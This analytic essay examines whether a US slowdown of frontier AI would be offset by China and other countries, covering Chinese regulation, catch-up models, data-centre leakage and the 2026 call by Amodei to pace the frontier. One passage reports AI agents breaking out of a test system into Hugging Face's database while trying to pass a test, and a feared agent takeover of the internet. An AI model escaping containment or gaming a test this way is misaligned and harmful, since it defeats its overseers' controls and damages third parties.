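Companies rather than government laboratories do nearly all of China's best AI work. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and the phone maker Xiaomi developed the country's leading models. An exception is some of Z.ai's 2025 models, which Epoch AI credits jointly to Tsinghua University, a public institution. The Emirati government's Falcon models come from a state laboratory, and none of them is among the 50 top-ranked models.

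This partly supports the argument, because the Chinese government doesn't need to be good at AI research if it can supply and protect companies that are. It also doesn't need to pick the right company, because several are close to the frontier and can learn from each other's published models. USCC thinks this openness has sped up progress among Chinese developers.

It also means that the leading programmes depend on customers and investors, a limit that state support is supposed to overcome. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term prospects of these models depend more on economics than on ability, because only real revenue attracts further investment. Chinese companies charge far less than American ones for access to their models and give away the weights of many, so they earn less from each advance. According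 to Anthropic, they have started to keep some of their best models private. This could bring in more money but would end some of the sharing that has helped them keep up.

The Chinese government could replace the lost money if investors withdrew. But it has not yet had to fund a frontier developer through a long unprofitable period, and its dedicated AI fund is small compared with American spending. Chinese AI companies would also still be short of chips.

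## Whether authoritarian governments face fewer limits

Premise 4 is that rival governments will not choose to hold back their AI programmes. People often defend it by saying that authoritarian countries such as China and the Gulf monarchies are less constrained than democracies. This could mean that the public objects less to AI, that the public can't change policy by objecting, or that the government has no reason of its own to hold back. A country can fit one of these descriptions and not the others. For example, its people may dislike AI but be unable to stop it, while its rulers restrict it because they fear losing control of information.

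### What the public thinks

Chinese people report much more trust in AI than Americans do. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries. According to press reports, 87% of respondents in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans think AI's effect on society today is mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% call it positive.

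Survey answers in China may not be candid, though. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much people hide. They show respondents several statements and ask how many they agree with, not which ones. Half the respondents see an additional, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with it. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method to study support for the Chinese Communist Party. More than 90% of respondents expressed support when asked directly, but the estimates from the list experiments were 50–70%.

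If fear inflated reported trust in AI by the same 20 to 40 points, the true Chinese figure would be 47–67%, still well above the American one. The inflation is probably smaller, because criticising a technology is less dangerous than criticising the party. Online polls in China also over-represent educated city dwellers, who may like AI more than other people do. Trust in AI is probably higher in China than in America, but by less than the polls show.

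Evidence from the Gulf is weaker. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 47 countries and found that about three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with two in five in advanced ones. The emerging group included the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but also India and Nigeria, so the figure does not measure trust in the Gulf alone. Nearly nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, and most of them need a visa to stay, so they have good reason not to complain publicly about a government project.

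People can also trust AI without consenting to everything done with it. Gallup asked Americans about data centres near their homes, which is a harder test than Edelman's question. Some Chinese acceptance also sounds more like resignation. Chan and Fu (2026), in *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, interviewed a programmer in Beijing whose company laid him off along with about 160 colleagues. He said that people have to use AI because everyone else does. An analyst at the research firm Plenum told them that people in China seemed far less hostile to AI than people elsewhere, but unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 is already about 15%. If AI pushes that rate much higher, opinion could change.

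### Protest in Lianyungang

Chinese protesters have sometimes stopped large projects. In August 2016, residents of Lianyungang, a coastal city in Jiangsu province, heard that a plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel might be built there. The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation planned to build it with the French company Areva for 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), according to Reuters' *China halts work on $15b nuclear waste project after protests* (2016). Thousands of people protested over the weekend. Riot police broke up the protest on Sunday, and officials said at a press conference that evening that they were still considering several places along the coast, as Sixth Tone (2016) reported. The protests continued. The police banned unauthorised gatherings, according to Macau Daily Times' *Lianyungang suspends search for nuclear fuel facility*, and on Wednesday the city government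 suspended work on the project.

The city conceded in less than a week, much faster than New Mexico officials dealt with the objections to Project Jupiter. Its residents couldn't vote out the government or rely on the courts, but local officials in China answer to superiors who care a great deal about public order.

However, the project was at an early stage. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Local protests in China against future reprocessing plant* (2016), Areva and its Chinese partner were still negotiating, and Lianyungang suspended only the preliminary work on choosing a site. China has since built smaller reprocessing plants in the desert of Gansu province, so the protesters changed where the country reprocesses fuel but did not stop it from doing so.

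Data centres are less likely to provoke this kind of protest. They don't create the same fear of radiation, and many of the newest are in thinly populated parts of the north and west. The Chinese government also sets household electricity prices, so residents are less likely to blame a data centre for their bills. Even a successful protest might not reduce China's computing power much, because the country is short of chips and has had idle data centres. Lianyungang is also a single case from ten years ago, and the authorities have tightened their control over protest and online discussion since then.

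### The government's own restrictions

The Chinese government has imposed many restrictions on AI for its own reasons. Most of these restrictions apply after a developer has trained a model.

| Measure | Date | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and content rules for generative AI | Since 2023 | Release to the public |
| Ethics reviews | April 2026 | Research and development |
| Court rulings and guidelines on job losses | 2025–2026 | Use by employers |
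| Travel limits | 2026 | Movement of researchers and founders |
| Proposed export controls | October 2026 | Transfer of technology abroad |

Control of information has been the main motive for China's AI rules. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic images and text to the party's long-standing worries about online content. Under the rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a developer whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. Under official standards, developers must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political content. They must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

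These requirements take staff time and can delay a launch, but they don't limit a model's size or computing power. They also exempt work that developers don't offer to the public. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so registration is not much of a barrier. The government also softened the rules before they took effect. A draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data were accurate, which nobody can do with text from the whole internet. In the final version, the government asked them to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The Carnegie Endowment finds that academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies help shape such rules, so Chinese developers have some influence over them even without elections.

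China's ethics reviews could affect development more directly because they cover research. Ten government agencies issued the review rules on a trial basis in April 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. But institutions are mainly responsible for reviewing their own research, so the reviews are a mild check on a company that wants to release a model. China has no comprehensive AI law yet. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that the legislature put one on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published a draft.

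China's Supreme People's Court has taken a fairly lenient approach to liability. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that people harmed by AI software must show that the provider was at fault, though developers owe users more care as their systems become more autonomous. This gives companies a reason to be careful with agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) without stopping them from building better ones.

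### Jobs, passports and exports

Chinese law protects workers from AI more than American law does. A Hangzhou technology company paid a man named Zhou 300,000 yuan ($43,900) a year to check language models' answers. When AI took over the work, the company offered him a lower position with a 40% pay cut, then dismissed him when he refused. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI didn't make it impossible to continue his contract (Pak, 2026, *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*). An arbitration panel in Beijing had reached a similar decision about a mapping worker. Most American employers could have dismissed either man without giving a reason.

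The rulings may have little effect. Commenters quoted in ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* argue that most workers avoid arbitration because it is tedious and might put off future employers. A company that loses may only have to pay the severance it already owed.

In October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, went further with 18 guidelines on AI and employment. Under the guidelines, officials should assess job risks before approving high-impact AI projects, according to *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026). Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that officials should also manage the scope, pace and intensity of AI in labour-intensive industries, while giving priority to dangerous work and sectors short of staff.

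This is a government holding AI back because it fears unemployment, which premise 4 seems to rule out. But the guidelines apply to the use of AI, so they affect frontier development only by reducing what customers spend on AI. The government is also running a national campaign to spread AI through industry, and it hasn't specified who will pay for income support and retraining. Officials who want growth could easily treat the assessments as a formality.

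China's travel limits are meant to protect AI development. Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to go abroad. Some have had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the authorities stopped two founders of Manus, an AI agent start-up, from leaving the country after the company's $2 billion sale to Meta.

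In the short run this keeps skilled people in Chinese laboratories, which should help the laboratories. In the long run it may hurt them, because Chinese researchers working abroad have less reason to return if they might lose their passports, and ambitious founders have more reason to leave before they become important.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would restrict exports of other technologies, including designs for three-dimensional AI chips. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and the controls would not cover technology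 already published. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

None of this stops a company from training a better model in China. It could reduce income from abroad, though so far Beijing seems willing to approve releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the new registration for open release within a week of the announcement, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stricter enforcement could do more damage than the government intends, because Chinese developers learn from one another's open-weight models, and a company can't publish weights for its domestic rivals while keeping them from foreigners. If Beijing refused permission to publish the best models, it would slow the developers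 that rely on them.

None of these measures caps training, and the travel limits and export controls are partly meant to help China compete. Premise 4 therefore holds for now, although the Chinese government has its own reasons to restrict AI.

### Spreading AI or leading it

A government can also have priorities other than advancing the frontier. Many observers think Beijing cares more about using AI throughout the economy than about building the most capable system. Its "AI Plus" initiative, launched in August 2025, aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. There is no equivalent target for beating American models. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Chan and Fu that the government's enthusiasm for spreading AI across the economy is specific to China. The share of industrial companies that said they used AI models and agents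 rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, according to the research firm IDC.

If this view is right, China would have less reason to make up for progress lost elsewhere. A government that mainly wants better factories can be content to stay a few months behind the frontier. Chinese companies still have their own ambitions, but they would have to fund the most expensive research with little state help.

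The usual reply is that Beijing's priorities could change quickly, and security concerns already seem to be changing them. AsiaOne reports that the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos have worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions. If China's leaders decided that their security depended on frontier AI, they wouldn't have to win over a legislature or wait for an election.

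China could also move faster than its chip shortage might suggest by concentrating the chips it has. If four developers each held a quarter of the country's training compute and the government gave all of it to one, that developer's supply would quadruple. The computing power of the world's largest AI site doubles every seven months, so it would take 14 months to grow as much.

The real gain would be smaller because the chips are of different makes and sit in different cities, which makes them hard to use for a single training run, and many are being used to serve customers. The gain would also come only once, and the government would give up the competition among several strong companies that has served China well. Beijing could change its priorities in a week, but it would probably need a year or more to reorganise the industry around them.

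### The power to stop an industry

A government that can override public opposition can also stop its own companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, and two days before trading was due to begin, regulators halted the share offering of his payments company, Ant Group. The offering would have raised about $34 billion, the most ever at the time. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. That July regulators removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it sold shares in New York. The same month, the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry within weeks.

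China's crackdown on technology companies wasn't aimed at AI, and it is hard to say how much it slowed the country's AI developers. It frightened investors, weakened some of the companies with the most money for research, and pushed capital towards chips and other hardware that officials favoured. The government began to relent in 2022, after about two years, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma and the founder of DeepSeek to a meeting of business leaders. A company that planned for steady government support in 2019, or for lasting hostility in 2021, would have been wrong.

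Similar reversals have happened in other fields. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of human embryos. In December 2022, soon after protests in several cities, it abandoned most of its strict Covid controls within days, although the controls were already failing.

Abrupt decisions make a country's progress harder to predict, but not necessarily slower. Suppose that lawsuits and permit disputes delay a democracy by 1.2 months every year, while an authoritarian state loses no time in most years but halts its industry for one year each decade. Both lose 12 months in ten years. The authoritarian state moves faster in nine of those years, and a rival government that expects it to keep going will be right in those nine.

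This example supports premise 4 in the near term, since a sudden halt is unlikely in any particular year. The premise is weaker over ten years, and weaker still if the halt tends to come when the leader has also slowed. A major disaster caused by an AI system could frighten the US and Chinese governments at the same time, and the Chinese government would face fewer lawsuits if it shut laboratories down. Democracies can also act suddenly, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when its licence requirement led Anthropic to disable two models. But investors in an American company know that it can challenge such an order in court with some chance of winning.

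If a disaster happened inside China, the authorities might keep it out of the news and let the work continue, which would be much harder in the United States.

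## How much of a slowdown another country can undo

If a rival government keeps its AI programme going while the leading country slows down, the rival's developers still have to make up the lost progress. Premise 5 is that they would. The leading country's own developers could also keep working by moving to a country with weaker limits.

### A model of a pause

Suppose the frontier advances one month of progress every month without restraint, and the leader then stops completely for T months. The follower is g months behind and moves at s times the leader's usual pace.

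The follower needs g/s months to reach the level at which the leader stopped, and until then the best AI in the world does not improve. If the pause is shorter than that, the whole of T is lost. If the pause is longer, the follower has made sT months of progress by the end of it, but the first g months only closed the gap. The frontier has therefore advanced by sT − g months instead of T, and the loss is:

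T − (sT − g) = g + (1 − s)T

The table uses a gap of eight months, about what the US government's testers measured for DeepSeek in April 2026.

| Pause (T) | Follower's pace (s) | Follower catches up after | Months lost | Months replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 8 months | 8 | 4 |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 16 months, too late | 12 | 0 |
| 36 months | 0.5 | 16 months | 26 | 10 |
| 36 months | 1 | 8 months | 8 | 28 |

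If the pause is long enough for the follower to catch up, the follower replaces a share s − g/T of the progress the leader loses. A follower moving at the leader's full pace replaces a third of the progress lost in a one-year pause and more than three-quarters of that lost in a three-year pause. At half the leader's pace, it replaces less than half, however long the pause lasts. A follower can therefore undo most of a pause only if the pause is long and the follower can keep up its pace without a leader to copy.

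A smaller gap makes little difference. If the follower were only three months behind but moved at half the leader's usual pace, a one-year pause by the leader would still delay frontier progress by nine months.

scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Most published estimates are backward-looking because a forward-looking estimate requires a forecast. They can mislead here because how long a leader can pause before the follower catches up depends on the forward-looking gap, which is g/s in the model. A follower that is eight months behind on the backward-looking measure will need 16 months to reach the leader's present level if it moves at half the speed the leader did.

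The progress that a follower replaces may also be temporary. After the 36-month pause with s = 0.5, the follower is ten months ahead of where the leader stopped. If the leader can copy the follower's work when it resumes, the world keeps those ten months of progress. If the leader has to redo the work at its usual pace, for example because the follower kept its methods secret, it catches up 20 months after resuming, and the frontier is then a full 36 months behind where it would have been without the pause.

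### Rules that slow the leader without stopping it

Most limits slow a developer without stopping it. Suppose the leader continues at a fraction q of its usual pace, while a follower g months behind moves at s times that usual pace. The follower gains s − q months on the leader every month and catches up after g/(s − q) months, provided that s is greater than q. With an eight-month gap and s = 1, the follower catches up in 16 months if the leader moves at half its usual pace, but in 80 months if the leader moves at 90% of it.

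In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much safety rules would slow American developers. He considered laws such as California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. By his estimate, two nonprofits that run similar tests have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train a model such as GPT-6.

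That is about a thousandth of the training cost. People at AI companies told him to multiply it by ten to cover staff, complexity and delay, which gives 1%. He added another 1% for possible future rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best before such rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large afterwards.

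Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2% increase in cost would shorten a lead by three to six days. His training cost may be far too high, since Epoch AI's trend only puts a leading model's final training run above $1 billion by 2027. But a developer's total spending is a better comparison, and $25 million is about 0.25% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. He concedes that ten rules costing 10% each might decide a close race. Together they would make training about 2.6 times as expensive and shorten a lead by five to ten months.

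In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of these premises but not the conclusion. He argues that a company can't separate compliance from the rest of its work, because coordinating with evaluators and lawyers slows down everyone else. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in its legal department, but he thinks the department strains the business far more than that share suggests. He also worries that compliance would put off young researchers, and that rules accumulate, as financial regulation did after 2008.

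Krishnan is right that the cost of a test can be much smaller than the delay it causes, but he doesn't estimate the delay. In the model, if friction slowed the leader by 5%, the frontier would lose about 18 days of progress a year, and a follower eight months behind with s = 1 would need more than 13 years to overtake. With a 20% slowdown, overtaking would take 40 months. Krishnan adds that how much a delay matters depends on the future one expects. If AI systems soon begin to improve themselves and the race is close, even a small delay could decide who leads, though it would still leave another country very little lost progress to replace.

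### A follower with nobody to copy

So far the follower's pace has been fixed, which is unrealistic if it learns from the leader's models. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a follower's speed into two parts:

speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the remaining gap, and δ is the share of that gap that copying closes each month. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks, so there is less to copy. When the follower catches up, copying adds nothing and the follower advances only at speed a.

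If the leader stops, the follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δg/a is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, catching up takes (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u times as long as the original gap. The AI Futures Project assumes that a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch a halted leader. This doubling requires u to be about 3.9, which means that copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress when the leader stops.

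Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes clear that nobody has measured this share, which follows from an assumed catch-up time of 12 months. If the original gap were four months and catching up still took 12, the share would be 94%. With a gap of eight months, it would be 58%.

If the follower starts eight months behind and the copying share is 80%, it catches up in 16 months, the same as at a constant half of the leader's usual pace. It then slows to about a fifth of the leader's usual pace. Over a 36-month pause, it advances the frontier by only about four months, so the pause delays the frontier by 32 months, compared with 26 if the follower had kept up the half pace.

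Copying makes an even bigger difference when the leader only slows down. Gan shows that a follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, although the gap may shrink. With a copying share of 80%, the follower's own research moves at about a fifth of the leader's usual pace. A leader at half pace would therefore stay ahead indefinitely, and the world would lose half a month of progress every month, none of which the follower would replace.

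The essay *America First* concludes that the United States might be able to slow AI worldwide on its own, without a treaty. It calls this speculation and proposes testing it by measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. It also notes that American companies could hold back public releases while continuing their internal work. That would lower s without slowing the frontier, because followers can copy only what they can access.

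The evidence on copying is mixed. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that in January 2026 users noticed Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes identifying itself as Anthropic's Claude. This suggests Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs, though a model can also pick up the name from the public web. Researchers credited K2.5's successor, Kimi K3, with genuine algorithmic innovations. A company that can produce those would keep making progress without American models to learn from, but more slowly.

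A pause would also make such innovations more valuable to the follower. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a new method narrows a gap only if it helps companies with little compute more than those with plenty. If both benefit equally, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. But a leader that has stopped training gets nothing from a new method, so every new method helps the follower catch up.

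### Chips, researchers and automated research

A follower's own research depends heavily on compute. Gan assumes that a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace, so a country with a quarter of the leader's compute would progress half as fast. This rule gives a rough value of s for different chip policies. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute the United States and China would each add in 2026.

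| US policy on chips | US additions as a multiple of China's | Follower's pace (s) | Time to close an 8-month gap | Months lost in a 36-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 31 | 0.18 | 45 months | 36 |
| No sales, smuggling at its usual rate | 10 | 0.32 | 25 months | 33 |
| Large direct sales | 1.7 | 0.77 | 10 months | 16 |

These numbers are rough because they use the chips each country adds in one year as a proxy for its total stock, and they leave out copying, which would speed up the first months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* supports a value in the lower half of the range. It estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025 and that sanctions made their compute about 60% more expensive. Those estimates give s ≈ 0.4 by the same rule.

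The differences between the rows are large enough that they would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal. China could undo 20 months of a three-year US pause if the United States sold it chips freely, but none of the pause if the United States stopped chip smuggling. American chipmakers would probably press harder for permission to export during a pause, because developers at home would be buying fewer chips for training.

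Researchers could also move abroad, as some stem-cell scientists did when American funding rules tightened. A long pause would leave thousands of specialists without frontier work, and a few hundred of them might be enough to speed up a country that is behind. China's new travel limits make it a less attractive destination, and researchers who went there would have less compute than they were used to.

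AI that automates AI research could raise s above 1. Gan assumes that research with a given amount of compute becomes ten times as fast between the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering and the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A follower that entered this stage during a pause could move faster than the leader ever had. But the leader would have entered it earlier if it hadn't paused, so the progress lost to the pause might still be large.

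The leader might do most of the catching up after a pause. In Gan's simulation, a developer that never pauses needs 18 months to get through this stage. One that stops research for the first 36 months, while a follower continues, falls behind the follower but still finishes first, in month 39.6. Its compute doubles every six months during the pause, so it has 64 times as much when it resumes. The pause therefore delays the finish by only about 22 months, and the follower contributes nothing to the recovery. This outcome depends on investors paying for vast numbers of chips for three years without seeing a better model, which seems doubtful. A pause caused by a shortage of chips or power wouldn't create such a stockpile.

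### Leakage

The share of a pause that a follower replaces, s − g/T, is similar to the carbon leakage rate in climate policy. When one country restricts carbon emissions, some production may move to a country that doesn't, which economists call carbon leakage. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the reduction at home. At 100%, the policy has moved emissions abroad without reducing the total.

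Measured carbon leakage is usually far below 100%. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) examined 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. It found a median rate of about 3% and an average of 14%, with much higher rates in small open economies and in sectors such as basic metals. IISD's *The State of BCAs 2025* (2025) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate of up to 25%. According to the review *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, forecasts generally predict leakage, while studies of actual outcomes find that some investment moved but have mixed results on trade in goods.

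Servers are easier to move than steelworks, though. Bitcoin mining is physically closer to AI because it uses specialised chips in a building with cheap power. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) identifies several cases in which a ban increased total emissions, meaning the leakage rate was above 100%. This can happen when miners move their machines to places with dirtier electricity.

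### Singapore's freeze and Johor's boom

The best natural experiment for data centres began in 2019, when Singapore stopped approving new ones because they were straining its land, water and electricity. It did so without passing a law. Developers found that they couldn't get permits, and officials acknowledged the moratorium only in late 2020, according to BeBeez's *The past, present, and future of Johor* (2025). Singapore had about 1,000 megawatts of data centres in 2021, according to trade minister Gan Kim Yong's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). The freeze ended in 2022, and by January 2025 the city had 1,072 megawatts.

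The Malaysian state of Johor, across a one-kilometre causeway from Singapore, had 10 megawatts of data centre capacity at the start of 2021, according to W.Media's *Johor* (2024). By July 2025 it had 487 megawatts in operation, 324 under construction and about 4,800 at earlier stages. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) puts the state's gain from Singapore's moratorium at $35 billion, with investment from Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba.

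DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024) found that supply had grown a hundredfold in five years, but most of the nearly 1,600 megawatts it counted was not yet operating. Operating capacity is a better guide to leakage. If Singapore's capacity would otherwise have grown by 10% a year from 2021, it would have reached about 1,460 megawatts by 2025, roughly 390 more than it did. Johor added about 480 megawatts, so the leakage rate would exceed 100%.

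That calculation overstates how much the freeze contributed to Johor's growth. BeBeez attributes the growth as much to the AI boom that followed ChatGPT as to demand from Singapore. Malaysia also introduced tax allowances for data centres in 2022, and a year later its electricity distributor set up a scheme to connect them in 12 months instead of the usual 36 to 48. Johor kept growing quickly after Singapore lifted its freeze, which suggests that these measures also mattered. Other demand had gone to the area around Kuala Lumpur before Johor had much to offer. Leakage from Singapore was probably high, but its size is unknown.

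Johor has since begun to impose its own limits. A state committee set up in 2024 rejected 30% of applications, and late in 2025 the state banned the two most water-intensive types of data centre. In 2026, residents held the country's first protests against a data centre. In November the state approved 21 million litres of treated water a day for data centres that had asked for 73 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). A property analyst told reporters that investment might now go to other countries in the region, such as Thailand.

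### Dublin's slower brake

Ireland's restrictions took much longer to have an effect. In November 2021 the energy regulator, which had said a moratorium would be inappropriate, made the conditions for new grid connections so strict that they amounted to one (Mondaq, *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*). Data centres' electricity use still rose from 4,012 gigawatt-hours in 2021 to 7,663 in 2025, or from 14% to 23% of Ireland's metered electricity consumption, according to the Central Statistics Office.

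The growth was possible because companies already held contracts for more power than they were using. *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026), from the national grid operator EirGrid, puts contracted demand at 2 gigawatts, mostly around Dublin. Average use in 2025 was less than half of that. The limits may be starting to work, since annual growth fell from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2024 and 2025. KPMG's *Ireland's data centre policy reset* projects that much of the growth through 2034 will come from existing contracts.

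Some investment went to other countries. In The Irish Times' *Data centre restrictions driving investment to other countries, says industry group* (2024), the industry's lobby group blamed uncertainty in Ireland, and research by its adviser listed more than €7 billion of Microsoft projects in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. Microsoft would probably have built in those large markets anyway. TikTok is a clearer case, because it shelved a second data centre in Dublin and chose to expand in Norway and Finland. Silicon Republic's *Capacity and speed* reports that TikTok cited the need for capacity and the speed of construction.

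The regulator replaced the strict conditions in December 2025. Large new data centres must now provide enough generation or storage to cover their full demand. EirGrid still considers greater Dublin fully constrained and sees room for only 150 to 300 megawatts in the west of Ireland. Developers are interested in building another 6 gigawatts, so most will have to wait or build abroad.

### Whether training clusters can move

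Training clusters are easier to relocate than most data centres because a developer can train a model anywhere with enough power, whereas a bank in Singapore wants its data nearby. Their size is a bigger obstacle to moving them. After four and a half years of rapid growth, all the data centres operating in Johor together had less than half the capacity of Amazon's site at New Carlisle. A frontier developer that had to leave the United States would need about a gigawatt in one place, and the Gulf campuses are among the few foreign projects designed for that.

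Moving abroad also doesn't free a developer from American law, which applies to American chips and companies wherever they are. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would use 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips. The trade ministry quickly distanced itself from the speech, because Washington's rules were against using those chips anywhere. BeBeez also cites a report that Chinese companies had flown suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia to train models on Nvidia chips. The next month, fearing that Washington would cut off supplies, Malaysia began to require permits for moving American AI chips.

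Moving abroad is therefore a good way around a county's moratorium or a shortage of grid connections, though most developers would try another American state first. It does much less against a federal limit on training, which Congress could apply to American companies' foreign sites and to anyone who buys American chips. Even against local limits, moving takes time. If developers built the capacity they were refused elsewhere a year late, relocation would undo only about half the delay, based on the earlier calculation.

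The US government's ability to enforce an AI pause abroad depends on American control of the best chips. Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. After that, a developer could leave the United States and buy chips from a country with no interest in enforcing an American pause.

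## How fear of a rival weakens restraint at home

A foreign programme can keep frontier AI advancing even if it never reaches the frontier itself. If American leaders believe that China would overtake them, they may reject new limits on their own companies or remove existing ones, and US development would then not slow. This is the second route in premise 5, and it depends more on what officials believe about a rival than on what the rival can do. The clearest test so far came in September 2026, when the head of a leading AI company publicly asked for limits and the US government refused.

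### What Amodei proposed

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, describes a letter from the summer of 2026 in which employees of leading developers called for the means to control the pace of frontier development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did several of the company's co-founders and some OpenAI staff.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents trying to pass a test broke out of the test system and into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody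 was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

He asked each frontier company to give outside evaluators employee-level access so they can check its safety practices and report incidents, and he committed Anthropic to this immediately. He also asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This step needs the government's help because competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law. Finally, he asked the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

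Amodei also wanted Washington to make it harder for China to catch up. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that the United States not sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling, remote access to data centres outside China, and distillation by Chinese developers.

Amodei proposes a coordinated slowdown rather than a halt to training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could make them much safer, and that American companies could slow down without giving up their lead. This is possible only if China can't keep up its pace. Suppose American companies take three years to reach a critical level that they could reach in two at their usual pace. A follower eight months behind would need 32 months at that usual pace, and would get there four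 months before the Americans. At four-fifths of that pace, it would need 40 months and arrive four months after them. The plan therefore depends on the controls on chips and copying.

### Support from competitors and refusal in Washington

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Amodei's competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement. Their support matters because an American developer's closest rivals are other American developers. In November OpenAI's best model roughly tied with Anthropic's, while China's best public model was about three months behind. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind its American rivals well before it fell behind Chinese ones.

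President Trump rejected the idea within days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, adding that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep that lead. He also called the companies' concerns a hoax and asked when business leaders had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, used the China argument more directly. On 13 September he warned that "China will overlap us" if the government begins to regulate AI development, according to Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because the country would "lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

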